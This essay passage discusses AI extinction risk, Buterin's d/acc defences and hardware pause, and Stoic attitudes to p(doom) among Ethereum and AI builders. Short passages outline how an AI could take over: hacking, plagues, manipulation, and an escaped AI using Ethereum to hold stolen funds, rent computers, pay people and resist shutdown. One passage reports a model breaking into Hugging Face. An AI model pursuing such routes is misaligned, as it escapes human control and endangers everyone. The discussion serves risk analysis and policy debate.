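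Liability could prevent many smaller accidents, and the precautions it encourages might carry over to larger ones. It is a poor deterrent against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Buterin also expects militaries to remain above the law, and he considers them the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

He would support the second proposal if he became convinced that liability was too weak. It would let the world cut available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so the bodies couldn't exempt a favoured army or company. Consumer laptops would be unaffected.

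If better algorithms each year tripled what developers could do with the same chips, they would make up for a 90% cut in computing power in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. That fits the one or two years Buterin wants. Catching up would probably take longer, because finding better algorithms requires chips too. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. That seems optimistic, because there are limits to how fast vaccines can be tested and ventilation systems installed, even in an emergency.

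The scheme makes it easy to pause, because any of the three bodies can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If each had an independent 5% chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, there would be an unnecessary shutdown in about one year in seven. The scheme also covers only chips made after manufacturers add the component, so it has to be in place well before anyone needs it.

Buterin calls both proposals temporary. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. Defences are supposed to make the world safer by then. An AI that wanted to take over might hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and he hopes defences against each of these would stop it.

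### Would the defences hold?

Liron Shapira, whose list of claims Robins used to calculate his own p(doom), debated Buterin in August 2025. He objects that defences that work against human attackers, such as hackers and terrorists, may not work against a superintelligence, which could look for weaknesses that no human defender has thought of.

An AI trying to take power would need only one successful route. If cyber, biological and information defences each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all three would hold is only 73%. These defences may also not cover every route. An AI might gain power by running companies so well that people voluntarily hand it control, which neither air filters nor verified software would prevent.

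Buterin's first essay pointed to smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer as problems that one generation of technology caused and the next helped to solve. These examples give only limited reassurance about AI, because all of them left people alive and able to work on a solution for years. Yudkowsky warned the Bankless audience that people would not have that chance with a superintelligence.

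Buterin acknowledges a related weakness himself. Some people hope that many AIs, owned by different countries, companies and individuals, would keep one another in check. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said this would be much healthier than a single all-powerful AI by any normal political theory, but that the balance could easily be unstable. If all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, a 10% lead stays a 10% lead. But if more capable systems also improve faster, the lead widens. Suppose two AIs start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1, and each grows at a yearly rate equal to its own capability, so that the weaker one starts at 100% a year. After 0.9 years their capabilities are

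1.1 / (1 − 1.1 × 0.9) = 110 and 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

The leader is now eleven times as capable as its rival, and the rival's defences are presumably of little use. Recursive self-improvement might look like this, though real systems could run short of chips or data first.

His long-term answer is for people to become more capable along with the machines. He would start with AI tools that people steer closely, then add eye tracking and brain-computer interfaces, and eventually merge humans and AI into a single superintelligent system. Wiblin suspects this is a vain hope. The plan would address Shapira's point about the gap in ability only if brain-computer interfaces improved quickly enough to keep up with AI, and there is little sign of that.

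Buterin said that he gives some probability to strong AI arriving in five years, some to fifty and some to five hundred, and thinks each case is worth preparing for. Even in the five-year case, he argued, the long-term work is what a delay would make time for. That is a good reason to build defences, but it doesn't show that they would be ready in time, and someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 should put more effort into slowing its development.

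Defences look much more useful against weaker systems and against people who misuse AI. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was not a superintelligence, and better security might have stopped it. Terrorists who design a virus with an AI's help still need it to spread through the air people breathe. So d/acc could remove a fair part of a p(doom) estimate that includes misuse, but much less of one that is mainly about losing control of a superintelligence.

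### Who does the steering?

Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, believe that technological progress, including AI, should speed up without central control. Guillaume Verdon, who runs the hardware company Extropic, helped found the movement under the name Beff Jezos. He debated Buterin in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (March 2026), mainly about whether anyone can steer acceleration.

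Accelerationists commonly object that whoever decides which technologies are defensive gains power over everybody else. The decisions are also hard. Research on how viruses spread helps both vaccine makers and people who want to start a pandemic, and an AI that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them.

Buterin shares the fear behind this objection. According to Coinlive, a crypto news site, he said during the debate that he worried about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands, but worried more about permanent, inescapable authoritarian rule. He argues that unrestrained acceleration could also lead to such rule, because if attack becomes easier than defence, people will look for a protector, who may never give up the role.

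Most d/acc work doesn't need a central authority. A foundation can pay for an open vaccine, and an engineer can verify a piece of software, without stopping anyone else's work. The objection is much stronger against the hardware pause, because three institutions would hold a switch for the world's large AI systems. Buterin tries to limit their power by making the pause apply equally to everyone. He contrasts this with proposals for the United States to win the race and then impose limits on China, which he thinks combine the dangers of racing and centralisation. But even an impartial switch gives power to whoever holds it, so he has accepted a small amount of the centralisation he fears in order to gain time.

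He also told Verdon that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four, Coinlive reports. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a four-hundred-year delay unacceptable. At the current rate, about 250 million people will die in four years. Even if AGI would end all death immediately, a four-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about three percentage points, which is a quarter of the risk for someone who starts at 12%. Over 400 years, about 25 billion people would die at the same rate, three times the number now alive, so by this calculation no reduction in the risk to people alive today could justify the delay.

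Buterin doubted, though, that humanity can choose the eight-year path. If it can't, defences are still useful, because people can build them without everyone else's agreement.

### Networks that nobody can switch off

People defending against a dangerous AI might want to turn off whatever it depends on, but Ethereum's developers are trying to make their network impossible to turn off. imToken's *How Ethereum Is Building Censorship Resistance Into the Protocol* explains that the network should stay open even if its core developers disappear or a government demands that it block certain transactions. An activist whose bank account the government has frozen could still receive money through Ethereum.

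An AI that had escaped its developer could use the same network. It would have trouble opening a bank account, which usually requires identification, but an Ethereum account requires only a secret number. The AI could use the account to hold stolen funds, rent computers and pay people to do physical work. Programs on the blockchain could also carry out agreements for it that no court would enforce. Because nobody controls the payment system, it could help an AI acquire resources and resist shutdown.

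This is less alarming because most blockchain transactions are public, so investigators can often follow stolen money. Also, an AI capable of taking over the world could presumably steal bank credentials or find human accomplices, so removing Ethereum might delay it very little. But tracing stolen money will become harder if Ethereum's developers succeed in making transactions more private, because any stronger privacy they give a dissident will also be available to an AI that steals money.

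Buterin's standard for d/acc is that a tool should be naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying. An air filter clearly meets it. Ethereum is more like a road, which people can use for good or harm. He values its neutrality because he doesn't trust any authority to decide who may use it, which is a reasonable political position. But that neutrality makes it harder to count the network itself as a defence against AI.

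### How much Ethereum work lowers AI risk

Ethereum's November 2024 developer conference included a day of d/acc talks, which Buterin introduced with a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024). In his 2025 essay, he described d/acc as extending crypto's underlying values, such as decentralisation and resistance to censorship, to other areas of technology. Those values therefore predate d/acc. Roberts (2026) traces Ethereum to 2013, when Buterin devised it, and notes that the promise of a global computer open to everyone is more than a decade old. A developer who worked on censorship resistance before 2023 and now calls it d/acc may be doing the same work.

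The current plans show that the case is mixed. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin puts privacy and quantum resistance front and center* (2026) reports that strong privacy, quantum safety and a leaner protocol core are now priorities in the roadmap to 2029. The 2023 roadmap did not include strong privacy or quantum safety. It also did not include native rollups, which process transactions in batches that Ethereum itself checks, or gas futures, which let users fix the price of later transaction fees.

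| Work | Likely effect on AI risk |
|---|---|
| Formal verification and secure hardware | Useful, if other industries adopt the tools |
| Privacy | Makes AI surveillance harder, but also makes stolen money harder to trace |
| Quantum safety | Small, since it protects against a different technology |
| Leaner protocol | Small, since fewer bugs mostly benefit Ethereum |
| Native rollups and gas futures | Almost none |

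One way to spot relabelled work is to ask whether developers would do it if they thought p(doom) was zero. They would want nearly everything in the table anyway, because Ethereum holds a great deal of money and its users want cheap, private and secure transactions. Work done for other reasons can still reduce the risk, since the security of verified software doesn't depend on why developers wrote it. But in that case p(doom) isn't what keeps them working.

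Ethereum's experiments with funding may matter more to d/acc than the network itself. Open vaccines and free security tools benefit everyone, including people who don't pay, so they are hard to run as businesses. Buterin helped develop quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, with a sponsor paying the difference. A hundred people who give $1 each raise $10,000 for their project, while one person who gives $100 raises $100. This favours projects that many people want, but Buterin concedes that it can become a popularity contest and neglect obscure but essential software.

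In his newer method, deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a given result, and by how much. AI models then compete to fill in the comparisons the jurors didn't make. If either method directed serious money to pandemic defence, it would probably do more to reduce AI risk than most changes to the protocol.

In a March 2026 post, Buterin wrote that Ethereum had been playing "a very limited role in making people's lives better", as Bankless' *Vitalik* reports. He proposed that its developers see themselves as part of a wider group building "sanctuary technologies", free, open-source tools that let people live, work and cooperate under outside pressure. Live Bitcoin News lists his examples of technologies that already help, none of which is a blockchain: the satellite internet service Starlink, the messaging app Signal, Community Notes and open AI models that run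 on a person's own computer. Ten days after the post, the Ethereum Foundation adopted the idea in a 38-page mandate, according to Blockchain Commons.

The new term shifts the emphasis to the danger that someone will use AI to seize power permanently, because a sanctuary protects people from governments, companies and surveillance. A sanctuary offers much less protection against a superintelligence that nobody controls. This emphasis fits what Buterin says he fears most, but a reader who takes his 12% estimate to be mainly about extinction would overestimate how much of it Ethereum is meant to reduce.

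Nobody can measure a minute reduction in the risk of extinction, but even one that small would save thousands of lives in expectation. This reasoning can make any such contribution look enormous, along with almost any job that has a faint connection to AI. It is better to compare the contribution with what else the developer could do. Someone who can prove software correct could work on hospital systems or power grids, where the link to defence is more direct.

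Buterin's case is stronger than that of most Ethereum developers, because he also promotes and funds work on biology and other defences outside crypto. A colleague who works on transaction fees can't use that justification and would need another, such as the Stoic acceptance that the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake has discussed.

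## Stoic acceptance as a reason to keep working

Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, has said that AI will more likely than not bring doom, yet he is still working on a software upgrade due in 2029. At the end of an interview about quantum computers, he explained how he lives with this. The transcript on Ethereum's website, Bankless' *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake*, is misdated July 2025. Drake talks about Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and one of the hosts mentions plans "we make in 2026". The recording is almost certainly Bankless' *Ethereum’s Quantum Strategy with Justin Drake* (2026), an episode of the same length released on 23 March 2026.

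Anyone with a powerful enough quantum computer could work out the secret keys to many blockchain accounts and empty them. Drake thinks there is at least a 1% chance, and probably more than 10%, that such a machine will exist in 2032, so he wants Ethereum to have new cryptography by 2029. He also thinks superintelligence is likely by 2032.

Ryan Sean Adams, one of the hosts, noticed that Drake now added "if humanity survives" to his predictions and asked how he dealt with that personally. Drake said he was "relatively zen" about it because he had lived a very happy life and was now "happy to die". He put his p(doom) at more than 50% but said he didn't want to say so out loud, since that could make his own life miserable or cause other people to lose hope. He advised putting p(doom) aside and doing one's best, which Adams called "some level of stoicism and then agency".

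Drake's figure is less settled than it sounds, because he had been thinking hard about AI for only weeks or months and was inviting clever people to tell him why he should be less frightened. He gave no date and didn't define doom, though he was talking about human survival. A colleague had told him that Opus 4.5 was the first model to speed up his work rather than slow it down. Then an AI system checked a key piece of mathematics for Ethereum in eight hours for $200. Drake thought hiring a human to do it would have cost a hundred times as much. Both events are good evidence that AI is becoming powerful, but much weaker evidence about whether it will kill anyone.

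A few minutes earlier, Drake had given a separate reason for working on Ethereum. He compared humanity to people in a car that goes faster every year and has no brakes, and said Ethereum was one of the few projects working on brakes, which is the d/acc argument. His calm explains how he can bear to do the work, but calm alone doesn't give a builder a reason to build.

### What the Stoics taught

Stoicism began in Athens around 300 BC. Epictetus, a former slave who taught it in the Roman Empire, begins his *Enchiridion*, or handbook, with the words "Some things are in our control and others not" (quoted in Philosophy Feel Good's *When AI Threatens Your Purpose*). He counts our opinions, desires and actions as in our control, and our bodies, our reputations and what other people do as outside it. Modern writers call this the dichotomy of control. Epictetus thought that events can't make people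 miserable if they stake their happiness only on what they control.

Stoic acceptance doesn't rule out action. In the *Discourses*, a record of his teaching, Epictetus describes a passenger about to go to sea, who can choose the captain, the crew and the day of departure. If a storm then blows up, the passenger has done his part, and sailing the ship is the captain's business. If the ship sinks, all he can do is drown without screaming or blaming God.

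Cicero was not a Stoic, but his *On Ends* is one of the fullest surviving accounts of Stoic ethics. Its Stoic speaker describes an archer whose real goal is to do everything he can to shoot straight. He would choose to hit the target, but his success as a person doesn't depend on it. Plutarch, a later critic, thought it absurd to aim at something merely for the sake of aiming well. The Stoics can reasonably answer that a doctor can try everything to save a patient and still judge herself by the treatment she gave. This answer requires that the doctor actually be trying to save the patient, and that the archer choose a target worth hitting.

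The Stoics also rehearsed misfortune. After a fire destroyed Lyon, Seneca wrote that people should imagine in advance everything that can happen to them and their cities, because disasters hurt most when they are unexpected. Epictetus told parents to remind themselves, when they kiss a child, that the child is mortal. Many Stoics went further and believed the whole world would periodically end in fire, so in a sense their p(doom) was 100%. But they thought this fire was part of a divine order, not the result of human work, and that the world would begin again afterwards.

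Stoicism taught duties to other people as well as calm. Hierocles, a Stoic of the second century AD, pictured each person at the centre of a set of circles containing their family, their fellow citizens and all of humanity, and said we should keep drawing the outer circles inwards. Cicero, relying heavily on the Stoic Panaetius, says in *On Duties* that a person can be unjust by harming others or by failing to protect them when he could. Yu (2026) argues in *The Logic of the Inner Citadel* that popular versions turn Stoicism into emotional invulnerability and self-improvement, when the classical tradition was about disciplined judgment, moral agency and compassion. The popular version much better suits someone who wants to stop worrying about how his work affects other people.

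By these standards, Drake is only partly a Stoic, and Adams was using the word loosely, as most people do. A Stoic would approve of Drake's calm about death, but his reason for it, that he has already had a happy life, is closer to the rival Epicurean school. The Epicurean poet Lucretius told people to leave life like guests who have eaten their fill. Drake also said people need to keep hope, whereas Seneca approvingly quoted another Stoic's remark that if you stop hoping, you will stop fearing.

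### Dying with dignity

Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" on 1 April 2022. The title was partly an April Fool's joke, but he meant the argument. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises it as three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work; the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival; and the way to do that is to think of it as dying with dignity.

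Log odds are the logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, which adds about one unit if the logarithm is to base 2. Raising it from 50% to 67% also adds about one unit. On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% counts almost 18 times as much as the step from 50% to 51%. The scale is a poor guide to which of those two steps would do more good, because each would save the same number of lives in expectation. But it encourages people who think they are far from success, because they can make progress on it while survival still looks very unlikely.

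Yudkowsky also differs from the Stoics on what counts as doing well. Cicero's archer succeeds by shooting as well as he can. In "Death with Dignity", a person earns dignity by improving the odds, so effort on a plan that cannot work earns none.

Ladish accepted the first two claims for the sake of argument but found the third demotivating. He preferred the idea of "playing to your outs," from card games. A losing player's outs are the cards that could still win the game, and playing to them means choosing moves that would succeed if one of those cards turned up. This is probably better for morale, but Yudkowsky had warned of a related risk. People who assume something unlikely because their plan needs it tend to make more such assumptions. A plan that needs three independent pieces of luck, each with a 20% chance, has only a 0.8% chance of getting all three.

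The two men disagree more about motivation than about what to do, and neither attitude is an argument for building more powerful AI. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes how Yudkowsky's institute turned instead towards policy work and blunt public warnings. One reader welcomed the change, arguing that somebody has to slow down capabilities if alignment can't be sped up enough.

### Lewis, Musk and the hot showers

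The literary scholar C. S. Lewis gave similar advice about nuclear weapons in his 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age". He pointed out that his readers were already going to die before the bomb was invented, and that their ancestors had lived with plague and Viking raids. He wanted people to go on working, teaching, bathing their children and playing tennis, even if the bomb was coming, rather than huddle together thinking about it. This is good advice for nearly everyone, but Lewis was writing for people who had no part in making the weapons. His essay could have helped a physicist at Los Alamos live with the threat of the bomb, but not decide whether to keep working on it.

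Elon Musk's version is odder, because he talked like a bystander while owning one of the companies building AI. When xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". The year before, he had put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10–20%. How carefully xAI trains and tests its models is largely up to him, so by Epictetus's test he should not be resigned to it.

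AI safety workers have written a lot about how they cope, and *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a 2023 list of such writing, connects much of it to the discussion that followed "Death with Dignity". The writer Ozy Brennan later interviewed people who expect superintelligence soon and are relaxed about it. In the extract in *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, Matthew Gray, a board member of a non-profit that works on existential risk, says he has three terminal conditions: ageing, multiple sclerosis and AI. He worries less about multiple sclerosis because he expects AI to kill him first.

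Brennan objected that an actuarial table gave them another 47 years, and that they would be upset to have only five. The interviewees thought this naive, since a car accident or cancer could have killed Brennan at any time. They are right that the risk of early death is not new, but AI makes it much worse. Someone who has an even chance of dying in five years, and would otherwise live another 47, can expect 26 more years on average, which is 21 fewer than the table predicted.

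Another reader of the extract disliked how some interviewees used the word "control", because they said they had no control over the outcome and then spent all their working hours trying to prevent it. The reader remarked that nobody works hard to stop a falling building. The example of the Stoic archer can resolve this contradiction, because a person can influence something without controlling it. But then "I have no control" is too strong, and someone who wants to use it as an excuse should say how much influence they do have.

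The blog post *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism* is much harsher about the same interviews. It quotes people who recommend enjoying hot showers and drinking the good whisky, and an operations manager at a safety non-profit who wants to die fighting, by which he means staying in his job. The blogger concludes that they are performing a fear they don't feel, because truly frightened people do uncomfortable things, such as going to town meetings to oppose data centres.

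Comfort is weak evidence of insincerity, since plenty of people with a fatal diagnosis enjoy good meals and go to work. The blogger's comparison with fossil fuel executives also fits poorly, because most of the people quoted work for organisations that try to reduce the danger. It would better fit the researchers whom the journalist Jasmine Sun has been interviewing off the record in Silicon Valley. Qureshi, introducing a conversation with Sun, says some of them think their technology could kill everyone and are building it anyway.

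### What is up to the builder

An engineer at an AI laboratory can decide whether to work there, what to work on and what to refuse, even though she can't decide whether superintelligence will kill everybody. Philosophy Feel Good lists AI development among the things that are not up to us. That is right for most of its readers, but an AI developer's own contribution is up to her. Epictetus told the ship's passenger to be calm because steering was someone else's job, and he didn't extend that advice to the captain or to anyone damaging the ship.

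Alex Turner treated his participation as a choice when he recently resigned from Google DeepMind. In Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Turner explains that he left over a military contract that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. His 25% p(doom) was not the reason, and he believes alignment research is going better than expected, so someone could share his estimate and stay. Turner could not control the contract, but he didn't conclude that he also had no control over whether he took part in the company's work.

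Epictetus admired both people who refused to take part and people who stayed at their posts. In the *Discourses*, the emperor Vespasian tells the senator Helvidius Priscus to keep away from the Senate. Helvidius replies that as long as he is a senator he must attend and say what he thinks, and that the emperor may kill him for it. In the same chapter, Florus wonders whether to perform in one of Nero's shows, since he could be beheaded for refusing. His friend Agrippinus tells him to go ahead. When Florus asks why Agrippinus isn't going, Agrippinus answers that he doesn't even consider it.

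Both men were calm about dying, but they didn't decide what to do on that basis. Helvidius went to work because he thought the work was right, and Agrippinus stayed away because he thought the performance was shameful. An engineer can reach the same acceptance whether she trains a dangerous model, resigns or chains herself to the data centre, and whether her p(doom) is 1% or 99%. So acceptance can't be an argument for any of these choices, though it may help her carry one out.

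Drake's suggestion to put p(doom) aside has some support in Epictetus, who told his students not to ask a fortune-teller whether to stand by a friend in danger, because they should help the friend even if the omens predicted their own injury or death. This reasoning works when the danger is to oneself, but a builder's p(doom) is mainly a forecast of what will happen to other people, partly as a result of what builders do. A Stoic who took justice seriously would have to consider that forecast before deciding whether to keep building.

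Drake's "happy to die" remark has the same gap. He can accept his own death, but he can't consent on behalf of the other eight billion people. Adams had asked about his personal feelings, and Drake also said he was very worried about humanity. Nothing in the interview suggests that he would be indifferent to other people's deaths. It would be a mistake, though, to use his answer to justify imposing the risk on them.

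*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, an essay from 2025, shows that acceptance is much harder when other people are involved. Its author had recently become a parent and could not promise the baby that she would live to be a teenager. The essay recommends accepting painful feelings, on the grounds that people can tolerate almost any emotion, but not accepting the situation that causes them. Epictetus's advice about kissing one's child was meant to make the loss of a child bearable. He was thinking of fevers and shipwrecks, which parents could do little about, but many parents would rather stay upset about a danger that people are creating and could still stop.

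### Saying the number out loud

Drake said on a podcast that he didn't want to share his figure, out of kindness, but he shared it anyway. Cicero discusses a similar problem, in which a merchant brings grain to Rhodes during a famine and knows that more ships are on the way. If he tells the Rhodians, the price will fall. The Stoic Diogenes of Babylon said the merchant could keep silent as long as he didn't lie. His pupil Antipater said the merchant owed the buyers everything he knew, because we all have a duty to serve our fellow human beings. Cicero sided with Antipater and defined concealment as keeping people ignorant, for your own profit, of something they would want to know.

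By that definition Drake would not have been concealing anything, since he had nothing to gain from silence. An AI company about to sell shares would be in a very different position, and so would a researcher who tells friends the risk is 50% but tells reporters that there are "challenges". Coxon accused senior people in the industry of roughly this. In *The Discipline of Judgment in Care*, which applies Stoic ethics to medical AI, Eliopoulos (2026) says that ethical principles are not enough without habits of judgment, character and "institutional truthfulness". That seems at least as true of a laboratory that thinks its product could kill members of the public.

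Staying silent out of kindness also distorts what everyone else believes. Suppose ten developers have made estimates, five at 5% and five at 60%, so the median is 32.5%. If three of the worried ones keep quiet to avoid spreading gloom, the median of the remaining seven is 5%. Each of the three has spared a few people some distress, but together they have made the group look complacent. Others may then choose jobs or vote based on that impression.

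Drake's best defence is that his number was new and he didn't trust it much. Newcomers' estimates shift easily, as some did at the Harvard talk, and waiting a few months before announcing a guess does little harm. The defence weakens as a person gains expertise or responsibility, and Hubinger could hardly have used it.

### Despair, calm and anger

The practical argument for acceptance is that despair makes people useless. In *For Every Ailment*, a speech by a former therapist who works at Yudkowsky's institute, Gretta describes how easy it is to panic about the end of humanity, or to look away and busy oneself with things that don't matter. Neither is likely to help, and if calm people do better safety research, staying calm reduces the risk.

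In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky says he stays sane by disliking drama, by remembering that the end of the world isn't about him, and by simply deciding to. He doubts that many others can do the same. He has little patience for builders who make a show of their guilt. He thinks President Truman was right to be angry when Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the making of the atomic bomb, came to him full of remorse, because Oppenheimer was making nuclear weapons a story about himself. The same criticism applies to builders who make a show of serenity, since what they build matters far more than how they feel about it.

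A reader replied that avoiding hysterics is easier than knowing what a sane response to the world's ending would be, when everything a person does assumes that the world will go on. Another added that staying sane means taking in the news and changing one's behaviour to fit, which calm can prevent if it comes from not wanting to hear. *A Slow Guide* has a useful test for this. It's fine to change a painful feeling by correcting a false belief or improving the situation, but not by looking away from the problem if that makes you worse at dealing with it. Drake's advice to put p(doom) aside could pass or fail this test, depending on whether he ever returns to the question.

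Despair can also be a response to a real problem. *A Slow Guide* warns that depression makes every forecast gloomier, which is a reason to distrust a p(doom) formed during a bad month. But its author also suspects that depression may sometimes be the brain withdrawing effort from a plan that isn't working. If that is right, an engineer who feels sick about going to the laboratory should consider whether the problem is her mood or the job before she tries to treat the feeling with meditation.

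Some people who work on AI risk think anger would be more useful than acceptance. A parent who is furious that strangers are gambling with her children's lives may campaign harder than one who has accepted it. Shared anger brings people together and can stigmatize dangerous work, which might slow that work down. Calm can also be unconvincing. When someone says in a level voice that everyone may die soon, listeners may conclude that he doesn't believe it. *The cozy catastrophists* comes to more or less that conclusion.

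Seneca wrote *On Anger* against this view. An opponent in the book asks whether a good man won't be angry if he sees someone attack his father. Seneca answers that the man will defend his father because it is his duty, and will do it better with a clear head. Anger does make people choose bad targets and believe weak arguments, and in a dispute about AI it could end in violence. Angry campaigners who don't understand the technology may also discredit the cause.

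But Seneca's good man is rare. Most people who know that something is wrong but feel nothing about it do nothing. For ordinary people, anger is probably better for starting a campaign, and calm is better for the years of dull work that follow. This is a guess, since nobody has measured it for AI risk. Anger and calm can also go together. Shapira (2026) reports in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* that the writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse posted in 2023 that she was angry because she loved the world, later criticized the habit of telling people that the situation is hopeless, and then left the UK's AI Security Institute to speak more freely.

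### When the work doesn't add to the danger

Drake can defend his attitude more easily than most builders who might adopt it, because he isn't building AI. Adams asked whether a superintelligence might use Ethereum for its own ends. Drake called the point fair and answered that there are few other defensive projects to work on, but admitted that this might be "cope". Still, any harm his upgrade could do is small and indirect compared with the harm that training a frontier model could do.

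AI also figures in the upgrade's design. Drake wants to build Ethereum's new cryptography on hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is very hard to reverse. The main alternative, lattices, has a mathematical structure that he thinks a superintelligence might learn to exploit. In November 2026, the Ethereum Foundation said that AI models were finding software flaws faster than people could review them and had begun to improve on decades-old algorithms (The Block, *Ethereum Foundation doubles protocol security team, calls AI a 'more urgent risk'*, 2026). This makes the upgrade more valuable to Ethereum, but while it protects the network from AI, it does little to protect the people who use it.

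With a p(doom) above 50%, Drake should still ask whether the upgrade is the best use of his time. Suppose it is worth 100 to a world that survives past 2032 and nothing to one that doesn't. Its expected value is 90 at a p(doom) of 10%, and 45 at 55%. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by a fixed amount doesn't lose value as p(doom) rises. So when someone's estimate jumps as far as Drake's did, work that is valuable only if humanity survives should become less attractive relative to work that helps it survive. Calm may make it easier to notice this and change course, or easier to carry on as before.

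Drake is still working on the upgrade and, if anything, wants it done sooner. The Block reports that he proposed finishing by December 2028 at Ethereum's developer conference in Mumbai. The Foundation is keeping its 2029 deadline until a review in January 2027, while a group of its former researchers wants a 2027 deadline. Funding may be a bigger obstacle than morale. Protocol Guild, which funds Ethereum's core developers, lost 9.5% of its members in one quarter, leaving 172. One of its organisers warned that a funding shortfall could slow upgrades.

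If being at peace with doom helps Drake write better cryptography, there is little to object to. The same calm would also help a researcher who shares his estimate and trains frontier models, but by her own estimate that work will probably end in disaster.

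## The objection that builders may not impose this risk on others

Even if a builder's p(doom) is correct and she is right that the benefits outweigh the risk, everyone else can still object that she never asked for their consent. She can't answer this objection with a better calculation unless it shows that the risk is negligible.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and textbook author, made this objection at an AI summit in New Delhi. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes him as saying that governments neglect their duty when they let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". One bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of death, which is between Hubinger's estimate of 10% and Amodei's 2025 estimate of 25%. More importantly, unlike a person playing Russian roulette, the companies are risking other people's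 lives as well as their own.

Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. He therefore looks to governments and, NDTV reports, asked them to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. The pressure on executives may make them less to blame, but other people still have no say in the risk.

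### A taxi at an opening bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) starts with a family in a taxi. A bridge ahead is beginning to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5.

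He notes three differences: nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, far more is at stake, and the taxi driver asked his passengers first. He thinks all three give Altman reason to be even more careful than the driver. The point about the stakes is doubtful, because AI also offers far more than five minutes. The point about asking is much stronger. If the passengers had said yes, the jump would still have been foolish, but they couldn't have complained that the driver forced it on them. GPT-5's release caused no catastrophe, but that shows little about whether the release was right, since 99 out of 100 such jumps would also end safely.

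Häggström borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson's is 2%, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at 10% or more. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. He doesn't think that calculation alone shows that taking the risk would be wrong, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

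He also warns against taking the full 2% risk with every new model. To keep the total risk at 2% over 34 releases, developers could allow only about 0.06% for each. And a Faust parameter is the risk one person would accept, so Aaronson's doesn't commit anyone whose limit is lower.

The programmer Casey Muratori has a much lower limit. In *Even 0.1% P(Doom) Is Unacceptable*, after Shapira compared AI to cars, Muratori asked whether Shapira would drive to work every day in a car with a 0.1% chance of a crash that destroyed humanity. Shapira admitted that he wouldn't. If each trip carried that risk, commuting both ways for 250 days would carry a 39% chance of destroying humanity.

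### When people may endanger others

A rule against ever endangering people without their consent would forbid almost everything. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a driver may run someone over and a person with flu may pass it on in conversation. He concludes that risking other people's deaths isn't enough by itself to settle the argument. Häggström accepts much of this, and agrees that technological progress would stop if everyone could veto every project that might affect them. But he also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that anything less than a right to opt out shouldn't be called informed consent.

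Hansson proposed a different test in his 2003 paper "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance". He gives each person an initial right not to have others expose her to risk. Others may override that right if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can pass this test without everyone agreeing to each trip, because drivers endanger one another and all benefit from being able to travel.

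Superintelligence might satisfy the part about advantage. By Bostrom's figures, building it could improve most people's prospects even at a 10% risk, though waiting for a safer system might improve them more.

The requirement of fairness is harder to meet. A few thousand people create the risk, eight billion bear it, and the companies' owners receive an unusually large share of the profits. A cyclist who thinks cars are too dangerous can campaign for a lower speed limit or take another road, but nobody can move away from a superintelligence. The builders would die too, which makes the gamble less exploitative than running a factory that poisons only its neighbours. But they would still need other people's consent, just as a taxi driver must ask his passengers before taking a risk that could kill them all.

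Other philosophers would let people impose risks on others if they compensate anyone they harm. Robert Nozick discussed this approach in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It can work for car accidents, but like Buterin's liability proposal, it fails if a disaster kills everyone, because no one is left to compensate.

The size of the risk matters too. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and the country has roughly 240 million licensed drivers, so there is about one death a year for every 6,000 drivers. Each of the thousand engineers in the earlier example was responsible for 80,000 expected deaths. Someone can consistently allow driving and forbid the engineers' work, so Decker's examples don't show that opponents of AI development are hypocrites.

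### Planes, reactors and medicines

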